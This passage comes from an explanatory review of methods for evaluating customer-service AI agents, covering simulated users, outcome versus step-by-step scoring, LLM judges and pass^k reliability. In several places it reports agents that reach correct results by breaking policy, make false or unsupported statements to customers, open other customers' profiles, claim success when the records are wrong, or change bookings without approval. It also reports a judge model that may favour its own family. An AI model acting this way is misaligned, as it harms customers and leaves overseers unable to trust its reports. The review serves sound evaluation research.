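Both studies found that simulated users were too polite and that agents usually did better on average with them than with people. Their findings on wordiness differ but could both be true. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o averaged 13.4 words per message, barely more than the US participants. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never sends very short messages, which could happen even with a similar average if its message lengths vary less than people's.

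Zhou and colleagues' calibration measure is better in two respects. They defined a task's difficulty by its average success over all 31 simulated users, which makes regression to the mean a much smaller problem. They also measured the error between groups of people, 8.1 points, which serves as a baseline for the models. Seshadri and colleagues have no such baseline, so part of their 15.1 points might appear between any two groups of users.

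Both studies observed participants playing customers, not real customers with their own orders, and the participants could misread their instructions. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, the customer wants a shorter bamboo skateboard, the prices of all the options, the most expensive one, and a different garden hose. A participant might forget to ask for the hose, but a person who had bought the wrong hose probably would not.

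Such slips may explain much of the human results. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which used human participants on τ²-bench, attributed 21% of the failures to the user. Its success rate with human users rose from 61% to 75% when it excluded failures caused by the user or the test environment. The share of blame evidently depends on the set-up and on who assigns it, so neither 62% nor 21% is a good estimate for real customers.

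Zhou and colleagues tried to remove poor role-playing by having GPT-5 screen the conversations. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher had labeled good and accepted 2 of the 11 labeled bad. Screening makes the participants more reliable, but it may also remove some of the confusion that an agent would meet at work. If so, the real gap between people and simulated users is larger than it appears in the study.

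Role-players' conversations are good evidence of how people type, how much information they volunteer and how they respond to a confusing question. They can't show how often customers give up, because the researchers gave each role-player a goal and paid them to pursue it. Chen (2026) makes this objection in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* and tests it on 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message.

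Among customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about as much interest as the real ones. Among those who didn't, real customers resisted the sale 25.1% of the time and simulated ones 13.5%. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made its messages less enthusiastic overall, but they then showed less interest than those of real customers who went on to pay. The problem may be smaller in customer service, because a guest who needs a refund has more reason to persist than someone hearing a sales pitch. But if simulated guests never leave, the test would not penalize an agent that would exhaust a real guest's patience over a $20 refund.

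### Whether a test user only has to follow instructions

Builders of these tests can reply that a simulated user doesn't need to be realistic, because a test measures whether the agent can do a specified job when the customer supplies specified facts. The user has to pursue the right goal, invent nothing and give facts only when asked. Li and colleagues similarly defend ThinkingBox's cooperative customers, who are meant to be the same for every agent.

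*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures whether simulated users meet this lower standard. It uses 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent and each of seven models as the user. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task based on the user's private instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them. One criterion might be that the user doesn't give its phone number before the agent asks. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. The fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the user meets every criterion.

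| Model playing the user | Agent's success (%) | User's fidelity score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 |

The same agent's score varied by 15 points depending on which model simulated the user, and by 30 points on retail tasks. These differences are too large to be due to chance, even though each user model attempted each task only once. The agent's score is also a poor guide to the simulated user's fidelity. The agent scored higher with Qwen3.6-35B as the user than with Gemma-31B, even though Qwen broke its instructions much more often.

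In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. The error rate per instruction is lower, because a conversation is counted even if the user makes only one mistake. A user that followed each of six instructions 95% of the time would follow all six only 74% of the time.

The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early, in 480 conversations. On average, this changed the agent's success rate by only 4 points. Abandoning or changing the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered success by 52 points. An evaluator who looks only at success rates will therefore miss the more common fault. When users gave information early, successful agents made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions, so the test measured less of the agents' ability to find things out.

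The reply doesn't justify current simulated users giving information early, because doing so both breaks their instructions and makes them less like people. It better justifies leaving out frustration, typing errors and changes of mind, which a test can reasonably do if its builders say so.

The fidelity score has errors. One model both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person audited a sample. On the telecom tasks, a program can check whether the simulated user performed the required actions on the phone. Users missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, but the model graded the user as meeting every criterion in 23 of those 54.

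GPT-5.4-mini, the least faithful of the seven, also simulates every customer in ThinkingBox, although with a different prompt. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of its messages for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could affect the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 labelled each message separately, then debated their disagreements. They flagged 6.33% of the messages.

Two people then reviewed 120 messages without seeing the labels. Both agreed with the label on all 60 messages marked as sound, but each confirmed only about half of the 60 flagged as unsound. The true rate of unsound messages may therefore be nearer 3%, or higher if the models missed any, which a sample of 60 can't rule out. The audit didn't check whether the simulated user gave information too early. It also counted a repeated false claim only once, because the repetitions were consistent with the earlier conversation.

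For ranking agents, the overall rate matters less than how it varies between them. The models flagged 0.4% of the simulated user's messages in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B, but 19% with Mistral-Large-3 and 24% with GPT-5.2. People didn't check these rates separately. The differences may arise because some agents ask for details the simulated user doesn't have, and it makes them up. If so, agents tested with the same simulated user don't all face the same user behavior.

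Such differences are easy to miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate team at UCLA and the evaluation company Arena (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users working with agents on projects such as web apps. They told some users, for example, to approve broken work and others to favour one agent. Measures from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten faults. The behavioural part of the 451-person study's index detected none, though its designers had tried it only on customer-service tasks. All four sets of measures missed the favouritism, which had changed the agents' ranking.

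The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the team also designed the faults. The team then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions. One simulated user behaved most like the real users, but a different one came closest to matching the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions.

A direct check would be to have people repeat part of the test with several agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds. Neither their study nor Seshadri and colleagues' could test this, because all the participants in each study used the same agent.

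## What final-state scores and step-by-step scores each miss

Even with realistic tasks, tools and users, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success. Supporters of final-state scores want to credit any route that leaves the right records. Their critics reply that a route can be unsafe, lucky or wasteful in ways the records don't show. Microsoft's *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly guesses that an item is in stock but may guess wrong the next time.

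### Four attempts at an address change

Suppose a customer of an online shop, Tom Reed, asks an agent to change his delivery address to 48 Mill Lane. The reference trajectory has four calls: find his account by email address, check for parcels in transit, check for an open support ticket, and update the address. The two checks need only his account number, so their order doesn't matter. The shop forbids agents from opening another customer's profile.

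Four agents attempt the task:

- **Expected path.** The agent makes the four calls in the stored order.
- **Different order.** The agent checks for a ticket before it checks for parcels.
- **Privacy breach.** The agent first opens the profile of a different Tom Reed, notices the mistake, and then follows the expected path.
- **Wrong value.** The agent makes the four calls in the stored order but enters 84 Mill Lane.

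| Attempt | Exact-order match, tool names only | Any-order match, with arguments | Final state | Rule on other customers' profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Different order | 0 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Privacy breach | 0 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong value | 1 | 0.75 | Fail | Pass |

The final state and the rule together separate the two good attempts from the two bad ones, which no single column does. Any-order match combined with the rule would also work here, but it would penalise an agent that found the account with a different tool and pass one that entered the right address and then overwrote it.

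Comparing the final records can't reveal the privacy breach, because reading a profile doesn't change it. Comparing calls gives only a weak signal, because any harmless extra call would also lower precision to 0.8. To catch the breach, the evaluator has to write down what is forbidden and search the trajectory for it. A program can often do the search. *GroundEval* (2026), for example, uses code instead of a language model judge to check whether agents respected access restrictions.

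Some required actions also leave no trace in the records. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service in regulated industries, includes tasks in which a bank customer disputes a payment. An outcome check verifies that the agent filed a dispute about the right transaction, and a separate process check verifies that it gave the required disclosures first.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) combines such checks by multiplying them:

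*J* = *G* × *P* × *E*

*G* is 1 if the agent reached the goal, *P* is 1 if it followed the rules along the way, and *E* is 1 if there is enough evidence for the result. In one example, an agent's code repair passes every test, but the agent had earlier tried to write to a protected file. *G* and *E* are 1, but *P* is 0, so *J* is 0. The benchmark reports the three parts alongside *J* so that a developer can see which one failed.

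### How often successful attempts break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for what they call corrupt success, a correct final state reached by breaking the rules. They ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read each transcript with the policy. An attempt counted as clean only if it met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
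- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- The prices, dates and other data it reported came from its tools.
- It respected the customer's stated preferences.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed τ-bench's own grading and the percentage that passed and were also clean.

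| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed and clean | Airline: passed | Airline: passed and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of successes, depending on the model and task set, included at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks under the usual grading, but lower once violations counted.

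For each model, more than half of the violations in the airline cases were false or unsupported statements to the customer, and 24% to 35% were prohibited or otherwise non-compliant actions. These figures therefore don't mean that up to 78% of the successes were unsafe. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every violation equal weight. A wrong explanation of a cancellation fee can cost a customer money, but an evaluator may not want to weight it the same as an unauthorised refund.

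GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so few of the reported violations were false. But they only checked violations that GPT-5 had reported. If it missed more of its own violations than of the other models', the table makes it look better than it should relative to them.

The number of violations found depends heavily on which rules are checked. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a similar study, examined 58 τ²-bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received perfect scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This could affect the software that runs the agent, but few customers would notice.

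Cao and colleagues also found that the simulated user sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry the action out. Some of these attempts still passed by accident.

### Why attempts in ThinkingBox failed

The trajectory can also help explain failures. Li and colleagues wrote a program that reads the messages, tool calls and tool results of each failed ThinkingBox attempt and assigns it one label. The table gives average percentages for 14 models, and percentages for two of the five domains based on 15 models.

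| Label | What the program found | Average | Hotels | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A tool error, unmet precondition or fruitless lookup, and no recovery | 79.9 | 84.0 | 51.3 |
| Wrong update | A change that went through but left the wrong records | 10.3 | 3.5 | 29.9 |
| Incomplete resolution | An incomplete or contradictory reply, or a missing confirmation | 7.0 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
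| Missing update | No attempt at a required change | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix. The hotel agents mostly need to handle errors better. The insurance agents also make many changes that break a rule without triggering an error, so better error handling wouldn't prevent them.

However, the labels do not establish what caused a failure. An attempt can have several faults, and the program assigns only the first label that applies, starting with tool use. So 79.9% is the share of failures with any unrecovered tool problem, including those where the agent also made a wrong update. The other three percentages are minimums.

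A single label can give the wrong reason for a failure. In one retail attempt, a customer whose $745 stand mixer was 15 days late demanded a refund or a discount. The agent explained that her account didn't qualify for compensation, opened a support ticket and marked it solved. Its last message was a stray fragment, "In the meantime?" The program labelled the attempt as an incomplete resolution because of that fragment, but the attempt failed the test because the ticket should have stayed on hold until the carrier had resolved the delay.

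Comparing final records gives a different picture of the failures because it reports every discrepancy. Of about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 78% left at least one field with the wrong value and 25% lacked an expected record or change. These groups overlap. They also include attempts where the agent failed to change a field it should have changed, so they don't correspond to the labels in the table.

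In 85% of failed attempts, too, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that asked no question. Since about 80% of failures involved an unrecovered tool problem, many agents must have left a tool problem unsolved and ended the conversation as if the work were done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports that it has finished but the records are wrong. Final-state checks catch false success but not corrupt success.

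### Partial credit

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last both get zero, so a developer who wants to know whether a weak agent is improving needs partial credit. Averaging a task's checks can reward an agent that does nothing, as in the kettle example, but milestones like those in ToolSandbox avoid this if each one requires the agent to do something.

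*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 Linux desktop tasks into subgoals, 9.2 per task on average, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 74.8%. But GPT-5.6-Sol completed 93.1% of all feasible subgoals, compared with 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that GPT-5.6-Sol tends to get further before it fails.

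GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the attempts. Wang and colleagues were reassured because it ranked four Claude models above itself on complete tasks. But it ranked all three GPT-5.6 models above every other model on subgoals, so it may still have favoured its own family.

Partial credit helps a developer find where an agent gets stuck. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to let the agent serve customers, because a half-finished task can leave a customer worse off than if the agent had done nothing. For example, an agent that cancels a guest's booking and then fails to make the new one has completed half of its subgoals, but the guest no longer has a room.

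### Cost, number of calls and recovery

A company choosing between agents with similar success rates will want to know what each success costs. Li and colleagues divide the total cost of running a model, including its failed attempts, by the number of successes. In ThinkingBox, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4 each cost 13 cents per success, and Claude Opus 5 costs 48 cents. MiniMax-M2.5 is by far the cheapest per attempt, at about half a cent, but it succeeds so rarely that each success costs $3.13.

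These figures leave out the cost of fixing failures. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 115 more times than GPT-5.4 in 10,140 attempts and cost $2,336 more to run, or about $20 per extra success. The higher price is worth paying only if the average failure costs the company more than $20. This assumes the difference in successes is real, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

The number of tool calls matters for speed and for services that charge per call or limit their use. But a low count doesn't necessarily mean an agent is efficient, because an agent that gives up early also makes few calls. In ThinkingBox, MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 5.6 calls per attempt and GPT-5.4 averaged 11, but these averages alone don't show which was more efficient. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in TRACE by measuring efficiency only when the answer is correct.

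A slower agent doesn't necessarily waste more calls. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took about two minutes per retail task, compared with about 30 seconds for the other two models, but it had the best rating for avoiding redundant and irrelevant calls. A developer can reduce wasted calls by changing the agent's instructions or tools, but may need a faster model to reduce waiting time.

Measures of recovery help decide when an agent should stop and ask a person. Wang and colleagues count the steps an agent spends on subgoals that turn out to be impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist, because a count of tool errors doesn't show recovery. Claude Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps per impossible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. A company using Claude Sonnet 5 for such work might want to limit its steps. Success rates can hide wasted steps. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed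 every subgoal but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

### Language models as judges

Code can't easily check whether an explanation was clear or a disclosure was complete, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's output or trajectory. Many also write a rubric, a list of specific criteria that the judge applies one at a time, like the yes-or-no questions in ThinkingBox.

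*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with six experts, who labelled 1,302 attempts by web agents on five existing benchmarks. When a judge marked an attempt as successful, the experts agreed at most 70% of the time. For the benchmarks' own rules, which mostly check for particular text or page contents, the figure was 84%. But the rules recognised only 56% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, while GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, recognised 83%. One rule rejected the answer that the closest national park "is Acadia National Park" because it required the name alone.

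The table shows how this affected agents' success rates, in percent, on one of the five benchmarks, WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The judge was too generous to every agent and the rules were too strict. Both wrongly placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

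The judges often accepted what the agent wrote as true. In one attempt, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row and stated that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked for a box of cereal to be bought, and the judge reported a purchase although the agent had only put the box in the cart. Lù and colleagues also asked judges to identify unnecessary actions that could have side effects. GPT-4o mini's flags for such actions were correct only about 7% of the time. That would make it nearly useless for finding unsafe routes, which is a major reason to read trajectories.

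Newer judges agree with people more often, at least about whether an attempt succeeded. In *EVIDENT* (November 2026), three judges matched human labels 88% to 92% of the time on 126 attempts by agents that operate graphical interfaces. People don't always agree with one another either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed on 88.4% of attempts before discussing their differences.

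However, results from one kind of task don't carry over to another. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.82 and 0.87 in *EVIDENT*. *ToolTurns* (2026), also from November, is closer to customer service because its agents hold conversations and call tools. Its kappa was 0.68 for task success, and its weighted kappa was 0.53 for five aspects of conversation quality.

Judges are also more reliable on outcomes than on the steps that lead to them. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people on 94.1% of subgoal completions, close to the 95.6% agreement between human annotators and reviewers. It was much worse at judging whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step made progress. In *EVIDENT*, people and judges seldom disagreed about success but disagreed more about whether the agent had seen evidence for its claims. Evaluators need judges most for assessing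 steps, since code can often check outcomes.

Judges may agree with people more often when each criterion is narrow. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on phones, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria. That is much higher than the agreement on conversation quality in *ToolTurns*, although the two tests differ in many other ways. A good rubric score still can't replace checking whether the agent completed the task. In *ToolTurns*, the models' rankings by rubric score and by completed tasks had a correlation of only 0.23.

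Evaluators also have to check what the judge receives. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes software that left out the structured tool calls when it converted trajectories into text for a judge. The judge could see the agent's messages and the tools' replies, but not which functions the agent had called or with what arguments. Such a transcript isn't enough to reliably detect a privacy breach or an unauthorised refund.

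### Deciding what to score

Which score to use depends on where the agent could do harm. If an agent sorts files in a private test folder, almost any route is fine and scoring the final state is enough. If it answers questions from medical records, it may change nothing, and the harm would come from opening the wrong patient's file or giving an unsupported answer. An agent that pays refunds can do harm through the final state, by paying the wrong amount, or through its steps, by paying the right amount without checking who is asking.

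Evaluators can choose how to score a test before they build it by listing the events they want to prevent. If an event would change the final records, comparing records can catch it. If it would appear only in the tool calls, the test needs a programmed check of the trajectory. For the rest, such as misleading explanations, an LLM judge is worth using despite its errors. Actions that an agent can reverse need particular care. An agent that cancels a booking and restores it may leave the right records, but the guest may already have received a cancellation email.

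People who know the work could then test whether the final state is enough by reading a sample of attempts that passed the comparison of records and marking those they would have stopped. Cao and colleagues' review confirmed that violations had occurred but didn't establish how many a company would object to. If a shop's managers objected to none of the sampled attempts, scoring every step would cost more and add little. If they objected even once to an agent opening another customer's profile, they could fail any attempt that did this, even if the final records were correct.

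## Average success and success on every attempt

The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, even from identical starting records. The agent's language model and the one playing the customer both pick their words partly at random, so two attempts soon differ in wording. A small difference can change what the agent looks up or does next. Qwen3.8-27B changed the hotel room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, found that they tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order.

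How much this matters depends on the work. A programmer who needs a function that passes a set of tests can have an agent write ten versions and keep one that works, so the failures waste only some computing time. A hotel can't do this with refunds, because the first attempt has already moved the money and the hotel has no stored set of correct records to show which attempt was right. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents on industrial equipment maintenance, scores success on every attempt because repeated tries are impractical in industrial operations.

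### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation when Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, introduced pass^k for agents in 2024. When *k* = 1, both equal the average success rate, or pass@1.

If an agent's true success rate on a task is *θ* and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *θ*)ᵏ and pass^k is *θ*ᵏ. An evaluator doesn't know *θ*, but can run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and estimate both:

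pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. One formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts with at least one success, and the other gives the share with no failures. The evaluator then averages each formula's results over the tasks in the test.

Suppose an agent passes a task in 15 of 20 attempts, so pass@1 is 0.75, and *k* is 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts from 20. Only one of these groups contains all five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 1/15,504, or about 0.9999. The 15 successes form 3,003 groups of five, so pass^5 is 3,003/15,504, or about 0.19. The agent almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts, but it succeeds on all five less than a fifth of the time.

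A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this "plug-in" estimate is too high on average. It amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so one success can count several times. For example, if an agent's true success rate is 90%, its true pass^20 is 12%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts averages about 26%.

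All these formulas require interchangeable attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave nothing changed for later ones.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, while agent B succeeds half the time on every task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
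| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.9999% | About one in a million |

A company could give agent A the tasks it always gets right and have people keep doing the rest. It couldn't safely give agent B any task without supervision, although B would be the better choice for a programmer who can test every answer.

Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench's retail tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight only about 2% of the time. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, as agent A's are.

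Pass^20 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all 20 attempts at the same task. This differs from the chance of serving 20 customers in a row correctly, because customers usually bring different tasks. If each customer brings a task at random, the chance of serving all 20 correctly depends only on the average success rate. At 66.5%, it is about 1 in 3,500. Each customer also asks only once, which is why Milletarì and Kundu still treat pass@1 as a central measure. Pass^k is more useful for deciding which kinds of work to hand over to an agent.

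### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

Li and colleagues report that, over 20 attempts per task on ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 scores 66.50% on pass@1 and 47.53% on pass^20, while Kimi-K3, an open model, scores 57.37% and 17.60%. The two pass^20 figures almost certainly come from different formulas.

The discrepancy is easiest to see with Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues report its pass^20 as 10.93%, but Kundu and Milletari's article on ThinkingBox reports that it passed 38 of 507 tasks every time, which is 7.5%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different formulas. With 20 attempts and *k* = 20, the unbiased formula scores a task 1 if every attempt passed and 0 otherwise, which gives 7.5%. Li and colleagues used the plug-in formula, which scores a task passed 19 times as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, and a task passed 18 times as 0.12. These partial scores add the equivalent of about 17 tasks.

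Li and colleagues chose the plug-in formula because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than *k* successes, so it can't distinguish between weak models. An evaluator could solve this problem and avoid the bias by using the unbiased formula with a smaller *k*, such as 5.

Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly the 241 of 507 tasks that it passed on every attempt. The plug-in formula would have added partial credit for tasks it passed on some attempts but not all. The fair comparison is therefore 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The table gives both versions, in percentages except where figures are labeled as tasks.

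| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 as published | Pass^20, unbiased | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | 79.09 | 47.53 | 47.5 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 30.62 | 25.2 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.91 | 86.79 | 22.00 | 16.2 | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19 | 88.56 | 25.36 | 20.1 | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31 | 71.01 | 46.89 | 45.6 | 231 | 147 |
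| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 | 93.89 | 17.60 | 13.4 | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 89.35 | 10.93 | 7.5 | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble agents A and B. Their averages differ by less than a point, but GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 attempts on 75% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 20%. A developer using GPT-6 Astra could look for what makes 147 tasks impossible for it. Kimi-K3 can do nearly all the tasks, so a developer using it has to find out why it doesn't do them every time.

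Newer models aren't always more consistent. A Princeton study concludes that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. In ThinkingBox, the number of tasks passed on every attempt rose from 70 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 241 for its successor, Claude Opus 5, but was lower for GPT-5.6-Sol than for the older GPT-5.4.

Training can change an agent's consistency much more than the range of tasks it can do. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on other ThinkingBox tasks, using the final-state checks as the reward. Its average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and the number of tasks it always passed rose from 38 to 107. After training, it left the hotel booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. Milletarì and Kundu found almost no difference in pass@20 between the two versions, so the model mostly learned to repeat what it could already do some of the time.

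### How precise the scores are

Ten thousand attempts look like a lot of evidence, but 20 attempts at one task say little about the next task. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in an average over *M* tasks with *N* attempts each:

variance = *τ*² / *M* + *q* / (*M* × *N*)

Here *τ*² is the variance in true success rate across tasks, and *q* is the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*), the randomness within a task. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

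They demonstrate this with 20 invented tasks and 20 simulated attempts at each. Each task's true success rate was drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The average success rate across attempts was 48.25%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 34% to 63%, instead of the 43% to 53% calculated by assuming independence. By the formula, unlimited attempts at each task would reduce the expected standard error only from 6.8 points to 6.5, but adding 20 more tasks would reduce it to 4.8.

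Li and colleagues avoid the mistake with a task-level bootstrap. It draws 507 tasks at random from the original 507 with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 20 results for each task drawn. It calculates the average, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. For Claude Opus 5, this interval is 62.8% to 70.2%. It would have been a quarter as wide if the 10,140 attempts had been independent.

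An evaluator who only wants to compare two agents on these 507 tasks can ignore the differences between tasks and run more attempts until the comparison is precise enough. Most companies, though, want to know how an agent will do on tasks that aren't in the test, and for them even the task-level interval may be too narrow. It is calculated as if the tasks were independent draws from the work the agent will do, but Li and colleagues wrote theirs from shared templates in five domains. A company in an industry outside those five could treat the five domain scores as the sample, which would raise Claude Opus 5's standard error from 1.9 points to about 5.

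Small differences between published scores often mean little because an agent's results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied repeated runs of coding agents and found that some reported improvements are no larger than this noise. The gap between pass@k and pass^k in its tests reached 24.9 points.

A perfect record on one task doesn't prove that an agent will always succeed either. An agent with a true success rate of 86% still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt succeeds, which looks like certainty. *Don’t Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative that starts from a prior belief about the success rate and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally likely beforehand,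 20 successes out of 20 give an estimate of 21/22, or about 95%. Hariri and colleagues also report that pass@k rankings are often unstable when there are few attempts.

### The cost per dependable task

A company that wants to leave work to an agent may care more about the cost per task the agent always gets right than about the cost per success. Li and colleagues measure this by dividing the cost of all 10,140 attempts by the number of tasks a model passed in all 20 of its attempts.

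| Model | Cost of all attempts | Cost per success | Cost per task always passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | $800 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.48 | $13.30 |
| Kimi-K3 | $1,406 | $0.24 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $926 | $0.18 | $24.36 |

Of the 18 models, GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth by cost per success but second by cost per dependable task, and Claude Opus 5 moves from twelfth to fourth.

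The figures are useful for comparing models but don't give the cost of doing the work. One attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs about 17 cents, whether or not the model always passes the task. The $7.45 is closer to the cost of testing to find a task the model always passes, and that figure depends on the number of attempts. With 40 attempts per task, the total cost would double and fewer tasks would have a perfect record.

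The extra cost of a more consistent model is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra cost $851 more to test than GPT-5.4 and passed 103 more tasks on every attempt, about $8 per additional task. Claude Opus 5 cost $1,485 more than GPT-6 Astra and added ten tasks, about $149 each, and a difference of ten could easily be chance. These figures exclude people's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts recovery and review as part of the cost of a success, and a company that reviews dependable tasks less often may save more than it spends on the model.

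### Failures the agent didn't cause

One objection to strict pass^k is that it penalizes the agent for errors it didn't make. If the simulated user invents an order number in one of 20 attempts, the agent may fail that attempt and therefore the whole task. The table shows the best scores a perfect agent could get if such outside errors randomly spoiled a share of its attempts.

| Attempts spoiled | Highest average | Highest pass^20 |
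|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 99.3% | 87% |
| 3% | 97% | 54% |
| 6% | 94% | 29% |
| 12% | 88% | 8% |

These rates are realistic. The last two match the rates at which user errors blocked the task in τ²-bench's telecom and retail conversations. ThinkingBox also counts technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. In Li and colleagues' audit of the simulated user, 0.7% of the conversations with generated replies ended in a technical error.

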